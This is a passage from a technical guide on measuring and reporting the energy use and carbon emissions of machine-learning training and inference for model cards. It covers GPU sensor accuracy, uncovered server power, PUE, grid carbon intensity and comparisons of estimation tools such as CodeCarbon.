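*PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum et al., 2025) compared NVML with its own sensor, which takes 20,000 readings a second, on a newer workstation card, the RTX 4000 Ada. NVML's instantaneous reading followed the real power reasonably well but missed brief dips. The paper called NVML's one-second average "completely inadequate" for measuring a task lasting about two seconds. On an AMD card, the W7700, the readings from AMD's software closely matched the sensor's.

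Comparable tests of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, are hard to find. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* takes its power figures for both chips from NVML, sampled 20 times a second. It would be reasonable to assume a 5% error for these chips too, but that is an extrapolation from older cards. For a B200 at full power, a 5% error is 50 watts.

### nvidia-smi and NVML on a server with four H100s

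nvidia-smi gets its values from NVML, so one would expect the two to agree. Kocher and colleagues found that they can differ a great deal over short periods. Their server had four H100s, two Intel processors and 2,000 GB of memory, and a calibrated meter measured everything that its power supplies drew. They trained 500 randomly chosen networks on small pictures, one at a time and on one GPU, and requested a power reading from nvidia-smi every 100 milliseconds.

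They then compared the energy for each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, with the energy according to the meter:

| Reading (one GPU) | Correlation per epoch | Correlation over full training |
|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| nvidia-smi, without the epochs that had too few readings | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| NVML | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An average epoch took 11.8 seconds and should have produced about 118 readings. In 39% of the epochs, nvidia-smi returned ten or fewer, and these epochs always showed low power. Kocher and colleagues did not find out why, but the problem disappeared when they called NVML directly. The evidence for NVML is weaker because it comes from a follow-up with 20 networks instead of 500. Still, there is little reason to prefer nvidia-smi in a script. NVML also avoids the time it takes to start nvidia-smi for every reading.

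A correlation of 0.99 means that the readings rise and fall with the meter's, but they could still all be too low by the same proportion. Over full training runs, nvidia-smi read consistently low. The median run used 67 watt-hours, and the median shortfall was 8.3 watt-hours, or about 12%. With all four GPUs in use, the median shortfall was 12.2 out of 132 watt-hours, or 9%.

Sensor error may not explain all of the shortfall. The meter measured the whole server, so Kocher and colleagues had to subtract the power drawn by everything except the GPU. That included 811 watts for parts that no counter covers, a figure they describe as a lower bound. A typical run lasted about 21 minutes, so a shortfall of 8.3 watt-hours averages only 24 watts. If the uncovered parts drew 835 watts, there would be no shortfall.

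### The power that no counter covers

Those 811 watts matter more for a card than the error of the GPU's sensor. Kocher and colleagues added up the readings for the processors, the memory and the GPUs and subtracted the sum from the meter's reading. They did this under three conditions:

| State of the server | Power outside the counters |
|---|---|
| Idle | 783 W |
| CPUs calculating large prime numbers | 811 W |
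| Stress test of CPUs and memory | 941 W |

The remainder (fans, disks, power supply losses and so on) drew at least 2.6 times as much power as the one busy GPU. Over ten hours at 305 watts, that GPU would have used 3.05 kWh, and the uncovered parts of the idle server another 7.83 kWh.

The 700-watt TDP of one H100 overstates the GPU's power draw in these experiments and understates the server's. A model card that uses this figure should specify whether it is meant to describe the GPU or the server. The power not covered by the GPU figure is a smaller share when all the GPUs are working hard. Four H100s at full TDP draw 2,800 watts, so the uncovered 811 to 941 watts would add 29 to 34%. If other people are using the other three GPUs, it is reasonable to assign the job a quarter of the uncovered power, or about 200 watts.

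These wattages are unreliable for a different server, and a general multiplier isn't much better. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regression to predict a whole system's energy from NVML's figures for the GPUs. For 12 language models, the average errors ranged from 28.5% to 44.2%.

Kocher and colleagues recommend calibrating each server instead. Many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and often reports the total power. An administrator can take the readings without buying a meter:

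1. Leave the server idle. Note its total power and subtract the readings from RAPL and NVML for all processors, memory and GPUs. The result is the lower bound for the uncovered power.
2. Run a stress test on the CPUs and memory and subtract again. This gives the upper bound.
3. For a narrower range, repeat the step with a load that resembles the real work.
4. During experiments, add the uncovered power to the readings from the counters.

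Suppose a server draws 1,100 watts when idle, of which the counters report 400, and 2,900 watts under the stress test, of which they report 2,050. The counters therefore miss between 700 and 850 watts. If they show 15 kWh for a ten-hour training run, the server used between 22 and 23.5 kWh.

Some of these controllers update only every five minutes, which is enough for a steady load, but others are faster. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reads one every second on a server with two Blackwell GPUs and compares the controller's CPU reading with RAPL's, which is a useful check on both.

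On the server with four H100s, the calibration improved only modestly on CodeCarbon, whose total was up to 10.3% too low. The result was 8.9% too low with the idle value, 6.6% too low with the prime-number load, and 3.6% too high with the stress-test value. The main benefit is that the idle and stress-test results give the author a range that contains the true value.

CodeCarbon's estimate was this close partly by luck. Its old memory rule assigned 750 watts to memory that drew 12 watts, and the excess offset most of the power that the counters don't measure. The current rule would lower the estimate for the same server by roughly 700 watts, so without calibration, CodeCarbon's total for a server like this one is now less accurate.

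### Shared and partitioned GPUs

Several people may share one GPU on a cluster, and Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) can divide a large GPU into as many as seven separate parts. In either case, the power sensor measures the whole board. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* notes that NVML can't assign the energy to one part of the chip. Many partitioned or virtual GPUs also don't give the user access to the energy counter. According to AMD's *Power Queries*, AMD's counter doesn't work inside a virtual machine either. The user then has to ask whoever runs the physical machine for the reading.

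If the administrator can supply the reading for the whole GPU, the author still has to divide it. Suppose an A100 used 2.4 kWh in ten hours, and the author's job held three of its seven parts. Multiplying by 3/7 gives 1.03 kWh, which is fair if the other parts were similarly busy. If they were idle, the job caused nearly all the energy use above the GPU's idle level. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* measured about 77 watts for an idle A100, or 0.77 kWh in ten hours. The job would then account for the other 1.63 kWh plus 3/7 of the idle energy, or 1.96 kWh. An author who doesn't know what the other users were doing can report the range from 1.03 to 1.96 kWh.

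Without a power reading, the author can multiply the TDP by the job's share of the GPU and its running time. For an A100 with a TDP of 300 watts, that is 300 W × 3/7 × 10 hours, or 1.29 kWh. This estimate falls inside the range above, but in another case it could fall well outside.

Some researchers subtract idle power because they want to know how much energy a piece of code adds. This is wrong for a model card if the job had the whole GPU to itself, as it is for reserved CPU cores.

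### A short measuring procedure

For a training run on Nvidia GPUs that the author doesn't share with anyone, the following steps are enough:

1. **Test the counter.** Read it twice, a minute apart, while the GPU is working. If the value doesn't rise, use power readings instead.
2. **Note the set-up.** Write down the exact GPU model, the number of GPUs, the power limit and the driver version.
3. **Read every GPU.** *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* sampled one GPU in eight and assumed that the others drew about the same. This is plausible when all eight do equal work, but reading all of them takes no extra effort.
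4. **Save the values during the run as well.** The total starts again if someone reloads the driver, and a crashed job leaves no final reading.
5. **Add up the differences** and divide by 3.6 billion to convert millijoules to kilowatt-hours.
6. **Divide the energy by the device-hours.** The average power should lie between the GPU's idle power and its limit.

If there is no counter, the author can record the power during the whole run. On drivers that offer the instant option, this command takes a reading of every GPU each 100 milliseconds:

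```
nvidia-smi --query-gpu=timestamp,index,power.draw.instant \
  --format=csv -lms 100 > power.csv
```

A ten-hour run should produce about 360,000 lines per GPU. If the recording has far fewer, it has the same fault that Kocher and colleagues found, and the author should switch to a script that calls NVML.

An inference test needs more repetition. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy of training, measures small pieces of work by repeating each for five seconds, which is long enough for the readings to stabilise. It then lets the GPU cool for five seconds, because a warm chip draws more power and would inflate the next measurement. On an A100 or H100, the pauses that Yang and colleagues recommend are worth adding.

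If eight GPUs used 19.2 kWh in ten hours, they averaged 1,920 watts in total, or 240 watts each. As with a RAPL reading, the author enters the total average and notes in the comments that it comes from the NVML energy counter and covers only the GPUs. The 240 watts can also replace the TDP for earlier runs with a similar model, batch size and hardware.

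## From processor energy to the emissions of the whole site

When eight GPUs use 19.2 kWh in ten hours, the data centre uses a good deal more, because the servers around them and the building also need power. The emissions also depend on which power stations supplied the electricity, and this can change the result more than all the other factors together.

### The rest of the server and the shared equipment

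Processor counters don't measure the fans, the disks, the network card or the losses in the power supply, which together came to at least 783 watts on the server with four H100s. The simplest remedy is to read the whole server's energy use from its management controller. In this example, the controller shows 29 kWh for the ten-hour run.

Shared storage and network switches usually stand in other cabinets, so the server's reading doesn't include them. CodeCarbon doesn't model them either. Its developers consider their energy use small for local experiments, but warn that it can matter for jobs that mostly move data or communicate between machines. An administrator can divide the equipment's power among the servers that use it. If it draws 10 kW and serves 100 similar servers, each server's share is 100 watts, or 1 kWh in ten hours, which brings the run's total to 30 kWh.

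A reserved machine also uses energy while idle. If the team keeps the server overnight for another 14 hours and it idles at 1,100 watts, that adds 15.4 kWh, half the energy the run itself used. As with reserved cores, this energy belongs to the project, so it should go into the total for all experiments, not the figure for the final model.

A model that answers requests from users can use most of its energy while waiting for them. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) describes running the open model BLOOM on a rented server with 16 GPUs for about 18 days, during which it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh. An average ten-minute period took about 0.37 kWh, and a period with almost no requests still took about 0.28 kWh, so roughly three quarters of the energy went into keeping the model ready. The total averages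 about 4 watt-hours per request, of which only about 1 watt-hour went into answering.

A batch test for the card's inference field leaves out this waiting time. The idle share is somewhat uncertain because 207 of the 914 kWh were for memory, and CodeCarbon at that time assumed that memory drew a fixed wattage per gigabyte.

### Cooling and the building

Multiplying by the PUE adds the building's overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, the 30 kWh become 36 kWh.

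PUE has to be multiplied by the energy of all the computing equipment. A server's own fans and power supply count as computing equipment, so PUE doesn't account for them. Multiplying the GPU reading of 19.2 kWh by the PUE of 1.2 would give 23 kWh, which is 36% too low.

The best PUE to use is the operator's annual figure for the site. The next best is the operator's average for all its data centres, which many large operators publish. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a post on energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, shows these averages for 13 of the top 20 operators. Authors who can find neither figure need to use one of several industry averages. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007. The average is 1.45 for the largest site that each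 respondent's organisation runs, and 23% of respondents work in a data centre with a PUE below 1.3.

The 1.52 figure counts every facility equally, so an old server room affects it as much as a huge new site. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the sites by capacity and gets 1.36. The 1.36 figure is the better guess for GPUs rented from a large provider, since most of the industry's computing happens in large sites. For an older university server room, 1.52 is more realistic and may still be too low. Using 1.52 instead of 1.36 raises the example's energy use by 12%, from 40.8 to 45.6 kWh.

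A site with a low PUE can still use a lot of energy. If an operator lets the room get warmer, the cooling system uses less energy, but the servers' fans may run faster, and the energy they use is counted as computing energy. Donnellan and colleagues say PUE is best suited to tracking one site over time and advise against using it to compare a few different sites.

CodeCarbon assumes a PUE of 1.0 by default, which is right for a laptop but not for a data centre. Users can set another value with `pue`, which CodeCarbon then applies to every energy column, including those for CPU, GPU and memory. With `pue=1.2`, the GPU column would show 23.04 kWh for GPUs that used 19.2 kWh. An author who multiplies by 1.2 again counts the overhead twice and gets 27.6 kWh. To recover the original reading, the author has to divide the column's value by the PUE. The setting doesn't account for the fans and disks,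 because CodeCarbon multiplies only the energy of the parts it has measured or estimated.

The same confusion appears in published figures. Luccioni and colleagues compare BLOOM with other language models in a table that has separate columns for emissions with and without PUE. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the table lists 1,287 MWh and 429 g/kWh, which multiply to 552 tons. That matches the table's emissions *with* PUE, so the energy figure must already include the overhead. For DeepMind's Gopher, 1,066 MWh at 330 g/kWh gives 352 tons, which matches the emissions *without* PUE, so this energy figure excludes the overhead even though it is in the same column.

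### The BLOOM accounting

BLOOM's training in 2022 is an example of how the total grows, because Luccioni and colleagues also measured the energy use of the rest of the cluster. The model trained for 118 days on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The usual static estimate multiplies 1,082,990 GPU-hours by a TDP of 400 watts, which gives 433,196 kWh. At 57 g/kWh, the low carbon intensity they used for the French grid, that is 24.7 tons of CO2eq.

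They then measured the power of the cluster's A100 section in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. The paper gives a single figure of 14.6 tons for idle power and infrastructure, which the table divides in proportion to the measured power:

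| Source of emissions | Energy | Emissions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs at full TDP | 433,196 kWh | 24.7 t | 24.7 t |
| Idle power of the servers | 180,500 kWh | 10.3 t | 35.0 t |
| Network, storage and cooling | 76,100 kWh | 4.3 t | 39.3 t |
| Manufacture of servers and GPUs | – | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |

The total is about twice the first figure. Multiplying the GPU energy by Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 would have led to an estimate of only 30 tons, because PUE accounts for the building's overhead but not the energy used by the servers' other components.

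The 50.5 tons are probably too high, though. A GPU's TDP includes the power the chip would draw when idle, and so does the 64 kW for idle servers, so adding the two counts that power twice. The paper's measurements also suggest that the estimate is too high. At 400 watts each, 384 GPUs draw 153.6 kW. Adding the 91 kW for idle servers and infrastructure gives 244.6 kW, but the measured total was 200 kW. If 200 kW was typical of the whole run, the electricity caused about 32 tons of emissions instead of 39, and the total including manufacture was about 43 tons.

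On that interpretation, multiplying TDP by PUE underestimated BLOOM's electricity use by only 8%. The GPUs drew less than their TDP, which offset most of what the estimate left out. These errors may not offset each other for a small job on a mostly idle server. Adding a server's idle power to a GPU reading counts the GPUs' idle power twice unless the author subtracts it first.

These figures cover only the final model. All the experiments of BigScience, the research workshop that built BLOOM, used 1,163,088 kWh by the GPU-only method, which corresponds to emissions of 66.3 tons. On a card, the value in the field for all experiments would therefore be 2.7 times the value for the final model.

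### Emissions from making the hardware

Luccioni and colleagues estimated the emissions from manufacture by spreading them over the hardware's working life. They assumed 2,500 kg of CO2eq for a server, based on a similar server, and 150 kg for each GPU, which they describe as a lower bound because Nvidia did not publish a figure. With a life of six years and 85% usage, this comes to about 0.056 kg per server-hour and 0.003 kg per GPU-hour. Hardware that is idle half the time would have a much higher figure per hour of use. The estimate leaves out switches and cooling equipment.

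By this method, the ten-hour run on one server with eight GPUs accounts for about 0.8 kg of emissions from manufacture. How much this adds in relative terms depends on the carbon intensity of the electricity. At the 350 g/kWh used earlier for Germany, the run's 36 kWh cause 12.6 kg of emissions, so manufacture adds about 7%. At BLOOM's 57 g/kWh, the electricity causes only 2.1 kg, and manufacture adds 40%.

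Few cards will contain such a figure, since the usual tools don't supply it. Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024) note in *MLCA* that Green Algorithms and Carbontracker, two popular estimators, account only for the electricity consumption that the computation causes. An author who has an estimate should put it in the comments and keep it out of the emissions fields. Otherwise, dividing emissions by energy no longer gives the carbon intensity of the electricity, so readers can't use that calculation to check the figures.

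### Which carbon intensity to use

A grid's average carbon intensity depends on the area and period it covers and on which emissions the publisher counts.

The choice of area matters most in large countries. In CodeCarbon's data, US states range from 24 g/kWh in Vermont to 893 g/kWh in West Virginia, and the national value is 350 g/kWh. The same 36 kWh would cause 0.9 kg of emissions in Vermont and 32.1 kg in West Virginia. Chinese provinces range from 133 g/kWh in Yunnan to 680 g/kWh in Tianjin. A regional value is usually better than a national one but still inexact. The US values describe the power stations in each state, and electricity crosses state borders, so a server in Vermont does not run only on electricity generated there.

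A wrong guess about the location can cause a larger error than anything else in the calculation. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated the emissions of many models from incomplete public information. Its estimate for BLOOM was 220 tons, compared with a published range of 50 to 80 tons, and it attributed the difference to its assumptions about location and electricity mix.

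Researchers sometimes ignore the location on purpose. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's language model of that name, used a US average of 385 g/kWh for every model it compared. The paper also gives emissions based on each model's own grid, which are 27 tons for BLOOM and 82 tons for Meta's earlier model OPT. At 385 g/kWh, the same energy gives about 180 tons for BLOOM and 137 tons for OPT, which reverses their order. Like the fixed value in the AI-CARE tests, using a single intensity makes the figures a comparison of energy use, so a card still needs the intensity of the actual location.

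Publishers also differ in which emissions they count. A direct factor covers only the operation of the power stations, while a life-cycle factor also covers extracting the fuel and building and dismantling the plants. The relative difference is greatest on clean grids. Hydroelectricity has a direct factor close to zero, but CodeCarbon's table of fuels gives it a life-cycle factor of 26 g/kWh, compared with 29 for nuclear power, 48 for solar and 995 for coal.

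CodeCarbon mixes life-cycle and operational emission factors. Its country values are life-cycle factors from the research organisation Ember, while its values for US states cover only the operation of the power plants. Its values for Chinese provinces are narrower still, because they count only CO2 and no other greenhouse gases. CodeCarbon uses the national value for Tibet, so its figures for a run in Tibet and a run in Tianjin cover different emissions.

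### How CodeCarbon finds its value

CodeCarbon goes through these sources in order and uses the first that has an answer:

1. a value that the user has set with `force_carbon_intensity_g_co2e_kwh`
2. its table of cloud regions, if the machine belongs to a provider it recognises
3. live data from Electricity Maps, a company that tracks grids, if the user has an access token
4. regional data for the United States, Canada, China, Sweden, Norway and Finland
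5. the national value
6. a world average of 475 g/kWh

Of the three big cloud providers, only Google publishes carbon intensities for its regions. On Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, CodeCarbon normally has to use the later sources, based on the machine's location.

The output doesn't record which source supplied the value, even when CodeCarbon can't locate the machine at all and uses the world average. Using that average would make the reported emissions more than eight times too high for a machine on BLOOM's grid, about 20 times too high for one in Vermont, and 47% too low for one in West Virginia.

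If dividing the emissions in kilograms by the energy in kilowatt-hours gives exactly 0.475, CodeCarbon almost certainly used the world average carbon intensity. It prints a warning in some of these cases, but the author may no longer have the log. An author who sets the carbon intensity by hand before the run avoids this uncertainty and knows which source to cite.

### Annual averages and hourly values

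The carbon intensity of a grid also changes from hour to hour, with the wind, the sun and demand. Plewnia and Lichter, in *CICO2e*, tested how much accuracy an annual average loses. They took hourly life-cycle data for five European countries in 2022 and imagined a job that draws a constant 1 kW. For every possible starting hour and for running times from one hour to the whole year, they calculated the emissions twice, with the hourly values and with that year's average. The error is:

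(result with annual average − result with hourly values) ÷ result with hourly values

| Country | Average error, 1 hour | Worst error, 1 hour | Average error, 30 days | Worst error, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 44.6% | 231.4% | 39.4% | 123.5% |
| France | 27.6% | 294.7% | 12.0% | 30.7% |
| Germany | 27.8% | 183.3% | 7.4% | 35.1% |
| UK | 38.5% | 325.8% | 10.6% | 43.3% |
| Poland | 11.1% | 85.6% | 3.6% | 12.7% |

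The worst case, 325.8%, is a one-hour job in the UK that ran when the electricity was exceptionally clean. The annual average carbon intensity was about 4.3 times the intensity in that hour. If the average had been 250 g/kWh, a job that used 1 kWh would have been reported as emitting 250 grams instead of 59.

An error above 100% must be an overestimate, since an underestimate can be off by 100% at most. In an hour with twice the average carbon intensity, the annual average gives half the true emissions, which this formula counts as an error of only 50%. The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of how badly an annual average can understate emissions. It is also larger than the error an author should normally expect, which averages 38.5% for a one-hour job that starts at a random time in the UK.

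Errors are smaller for longer jobs because clean and dirty hours partly cancel out. Finland is the exception, since its carbon intensity differed so much between parts of the year that even a month of computing had an average error of 39.4%. In practice, the errors may be larger than in the table because Plewnia and Lichter compared each hour with the average for the same year, whereas someone writing a card often has only an average from an earlier year.

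For experiments spread over many months, an annual average is usually good enough. For a run of less than a few days, hourly values are worth the effort if they are available. The author multiplies the energy used in each hour by the intensity in that hour and adds up the results. Suppose the ten-hour run used 3.6 kWh each hour, and the grid was at 200 g/kWh for eight hours and 400 for two:

3.6 × (8 × 200 + 2 × 400) = 8,640 g

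The run caused 8.6 kg, compared with 12.6 kg at the annual average of 350 g/kWh.

### Location-based and market-based figures

Companies report the emissions from their electricity in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. A market-based figure uses the intensity of the electricity the company has contracted for, usually through certificates that each represent a certain amount of renewable generation. For electricity without a certificate, the company uses the intensity of the "residual mix", the grid electricity left after other buyers have claimed their share. The residual mix is normally dirtier than the grid average.

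Take the run that used 36 kWh in Germany, and assume a residual mix of 600 g/kWh:

| Method | Calculation | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 36 × 350 | 12.6 kg |
| Market-based, certificates for 80% | 28.8 × 0 + 7.2 × 600 | 4.3 kg |
| Market-based, certificates for 100% | 36 × 0 | 0 kg |

The computation, the machine and the power stations are the same in all three rows. The climate performance model card has a field for the energy mix at the location, so the 12.6 kg figure belongs in the card. Authors can mention the operator's certificates in the comments.

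If a cloud provider's emissions dashboard shows close to zero for a run of several days, the figure is probably market-based. Plewnia and Lichter point out that the providers don't publish their exact calculations, so a user may be unable to convert it to a location-based figure. The energy in kilowatt-hours is more useful, if the dashboard shows it.

The rules for market-based figures may soon change. Under the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol's current guidance, from 2015, a company can match certificates to its electricity use over a whole year, so it can count solar certificates towards electricity that its data centre used on a winter night. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* describes a proposal to match certificates to electricity use hour by hour and to require that the electricity could plausibly have reached the buyer. Under this proposal, if the run in the example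 took place at night and the operator had only solar certificates, the run's market-based emissions would rise from 0 to 21.6 kg at the residual mix. The location-based figure would change only if a more precise grid average were used.

The proposal includes exemptions for smaller organisations, special treatment for existing contracts and a phase-in over several years. A working group of about 45 experts developed it over two years, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and did not settle the matter. Trellis' *Update GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that respondents worried about administration, data and audits, and that some felt hourly matching should be optional. The Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, said the largest group of respondents wanted stricter rules but that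 opinions differed on what they should be.

The working group is revising the draft and will consider several reporting approaches side by side. Business Renewables Centre-Canada expects the next consultation in the second quarter of 2027, so the 2015 guidance still applies.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for companies' climate targets, will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation in each hour, though the matching itself is optional for now (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). These disclosures could eventually help authors judge a provider's claims, but they describe a company's total electricity use rather than that of a single run.

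### Why offsets don't reduce the figure

An offset is a payment for a project that reduces or absorbs emissions somewhere else, such as planting trees. Unlike a renewable certificate, it has no connection with the electricity the computer used. Hershcovich and colleagues reject reporting offsets as reductions because they consider offsetting a poor substitute for emitting less. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Energy Agency, which regard reductions as essential. Offsetting is meant for sectors where emissions are hard to avoid, once other technical solutions are in place.

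They also argue that offsets, particularly from planting forests, delay investment in cleaner technology. There is no agreement on how high a carbon price must be to meet climate goals, so the size of a payment is weak evidence that it has made up for the damage.

A team that disagrees with this view of offsets still has a reason to leave them out of the card. Suppose two teams run the same job in the same data centre, and one of them pays to plant trees. If that team reported zero emissions, a reader comparing the cards would think that its model took less energy or ran on a cleaner grid. Luccioni and colleagues also left offsets out of the BLOOM accounting, and they made no deduction for the heat that Jean Zay supplies to a nearby campus, although this may well save energy there.

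Hershcovich and colleagues give a related warning about efficiency. A team that halves the energy of each run but triples the number of runs has increased its emissions by half, so it shouldn't present the improvement as a reduction in emissions.

### What to state beside the result

A reader needs to know how far the figure extends beyond the processors and which carbon intensity the author used. For the ten-hour run, the comments could contain these entries:

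| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Processors only | 19.2 kWh for eight GPUs, from the NVML energy counter |
| Computing equipment | 30 kWh: 29 for the server, from its management controller, and 1 for shared storage and network |
| Whole site | 36 kWh at the operator's annual PUE of 1.2 |
| Carbon intensity | 350 gCO2eq/kWh, average for Germany, with the source, the year and whether it is a direct or life-cycle factor |
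| Method | Location-based; no deduction for certificates or offsets |
| Emissions of the whole site | 12.6 kg |
| Manufacture of the hardware | About 0.8 kg, not included above |

An author with only a GPU reading has 1,920 watts in the power field, which over ten hours at 350 g/kWh gives 6.7 kg. It is better to enter this figure in the emissions field and the whole-site figure of 12.6 kg in the comments, because a checker can then reproduce the result from the card's other fields and compare it with cards that leave out the overhead. If the author prefers to enter 12.6 kg in the emissions field, the comments should say that it covers the whole site. Otherwise a checker will find a result nearly twice what the other fields give and take it for a mistake.

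## How far estimates are off, and in which direction

The 6.7 kg in that example is accurate for the GPUs but 47% too low for the whole site, so the size of an error can't be determined until the author states what the figure should cover. Most published tests check estimates against readings from a meter at the machine's plug, which exclude the building's cooling.

### Fifty models on one workstation

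Fischer tested static and dynamic estimates on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and one Nvidia RTX 4090. The test covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, with between 2 million and 23 billion weights. All were already trained, so the results apply only to inference. Each classifier classified images for two minutes, and each language model answered prompts for 15 minutes. The true figures came from a plug-in energy meter, which software read from photos taken at the start and end of each run. Fischer averaged three runs per model.

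The static estimate multiplied the running time by 300 watts, the GPU rating in the online calculator of Lacoste and colleagues. This estimate was up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. Small models leave much of the GPU idle, so the workstation drew less than 300 watts when running them. It drew the most, 534 watts, when running a language model with about 24 billion weights.

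The dynamic estimate, from CodeCarbon 3.0.1, followed the rise in power from small to large models but was 20 to 30% too low throughout, often by more than 100 watts. One reason is that it leaves out the fans and the losses in the power supply. Correcting it means dividing by 0.8 to 0.7, which raises the figure by 25 to 43%.

Fischer also ran the classifiers on the CPU alone, and the errors were more than ten times as large in nearly all cases. For EfficientNetV2-S, CodeCarbon was off by 5,225 joules per 1,000 images on the CPU and by 12 joules on the GPU. But these are absolute errors, and a CPU needs far more time and energy to process the same images. If the true figures were, for example, 20,900 joules on the CPU and 48 on the GPU, CodeCarbon would be 25% too low on both. An author therefore can't work out from these errors what percentage correction a CPU-only figure needs.

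### How the result depends on the 300 watts

Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. With that rating, every static estimate would be 50% higher, and many of the errors would change sign:

| Metered power of the workstation | Error at 300 W | Error at 450 W |
|---|---|---|
| 214 W | +40% | +110% |
| 300 W | 0% | +50% |
| 400 W | −25% | +13% |
| 500 W | −40% | −10% |
| 534 W | −44% | −16% |

The estimate would change from too low to too high for any model that made the workstation draw between 300 and 450 watts. The finding that static estimates are too low for large models would hold only for those that made it draw more than 450 watts.

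The wrong rating also made the static method look more accurate than it is. Its largest overestimate and underestimate were roughly equal, and when they are equal, no other fixed wattage has a smaller maximum error. With the correct rating, the estimates would have been up to 110% too high.

The workstation drew more than twice as much power running the most demanding models as it did running the least demanding ones, so no single wattage, rated or otherwise, could have given accurate estimates for all of them.

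### Why other comparisons disagree

Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models*, compared seven tools on several machines, three of which had meters. In the longer of their two experiments, they trained a network that removes noise from pictures. ML CO2 Impact, the calculator of Lacoste and colleagues, assumes full TDP. Green Algorithms, another online calculator, multiplies TDP by the share of time the processors were busy. The table leaves out PUE:

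| Machine | GPU utilisation | Meter | Full TDP | TDP × utilisation | CodeCarbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, 8 GPUs | 14% | 2.10 kWh | 4.80 (+129%) | 1.15 (−45%) | 1.69 (−20%) |
| Server, 3 GPUs | 35% | 0.83 kWh | 0.90 (+8%) | 0.48 (−42%) | 0.79 (−5%) |
| Personal computer, 1 GPU | 77% | 0.40 kWh | 0.45 (+12%) | 0.37 (−8%) | 0.35 (−12%) |

On the eight-GPU server, correcting for utilisation turned a large overestimate into a large underestimate, because the corrected estimate falls to zero when the processors are idle, while the server still draws about 744 watts. The server drew about 1,020 watts during a shorter version of the same training, so 73% of the energy went to keeping it switched on. Guibert (2025) likewise found that CPU usage is a poor predictor of a machine's power.

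CodeCarbon was more accurate here than in Fischer's test, partly because its old memory rule assigned 0.37 kWh to the eight-GPU server's 512 GB of memory, which offset some of the energy it didn't count in other components. Carbontracker, which read the memory's energy from RAPL, estimated only 64% of the metered total, and version 3 of CodeCarbon would probably have given a figure closer to Carbontracker's.

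Two other tools, Eco2AI and experiment-impact-tracker, try to isolate the energy use of a single process. The text of the 2023 guide describes their estimates as higher than the meter readings, but in its table they are only 13% to 89% of the metered energy. The lowest value comes from a run of about one minute, and short runs are a weak basis for comparison because two of the three meters took only one reading a minute.

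On a shared machine, an estimate's total can look plausible even when its parts are wrong. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues repeated the training on a quarter of the eight-GPU server, using two GPUs, 10 of the 40 cores and 128 GB of memory. CodeCarbon reported 0.61 kWh, with 0.37 for the GPUs, 0.24 for memory and nothing for the CPU. The memory figure covered all 512 GB, four times what the job had reserved. The meter could not show the job's true energy use, because it measured the whole server and other people's jobs might have been running there.

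In *An experimental comparison of software-based power meters*, Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues (2023) ran standard computing benchmarks ten times each on the same type of server. In the CPU tests, their graphs show readings above 1,000 watts from the physical meter and below about 250 from the RAPL-based tools. Those tools therefore underestimated the whole machine's power by at least 75%, largely because they left out eight idle GPUs. CodeCarbon reported nearly twice as much as the other RAPL-based tools. Its old rule for estimating memory power gives 192 watts for this server, which would account for most of the difference.

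Correcting the software's power readings requires a test on the same machine at a similar load, because the error varies with load. For each extra watt that the software reported, the meter reading rose by 1.17 watts in the CPU tests and 1.18 in the GPU tests, probably because of the fans and the power supply. Adding a fixed number of watts would therefore not have corrected the readings, and a fixed percentage does not work either. If a server's true power is 200 watts plus 1.18 times the reading, a reading of 300 watts is 46% too low and a reading of 1,500 watts is 24% too low.

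The online calculators' estimates were often closer to the meter readings than those from tools that read hardware counters. Jay and colleagues kept the processors busy in most of the benchmarks, so assuming full TDP only somewhat overestimated the processors' power use, and the excess offset some of the power used by parts the calculators left out. The calculators lost this advantage in a memory-heavy benchmark, which kept the GPUs from working at full capacity.

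Comparisons without a meter can show that tools disagree, but not which one is right. Bannour, Ghannay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the carbon footprint of NLP methods*, applied six tools to models that find names in French texts. The longest run took 2 hours and 44 minutes on a server in their laboratory. Five of the tools gave an energy figure for it:

| Tool | Energy | Emissions | Emissions ÷ energy |
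|---|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 Impact | 0.68 kWh | 290 g | 426 g/kWh |
| Carbontracker | 0.81 kWh | 238 g | 294 g/kWh |
| Green Algorithms | 1.38 kWh | 350 g | 254 g/kWh |
| experiment-impact-tracker | 1.40 kWh | 78 g | 56 g/kWh |
| Energy Usage | 0.0012 kWh | 0.5 g | 424 g/kWh |

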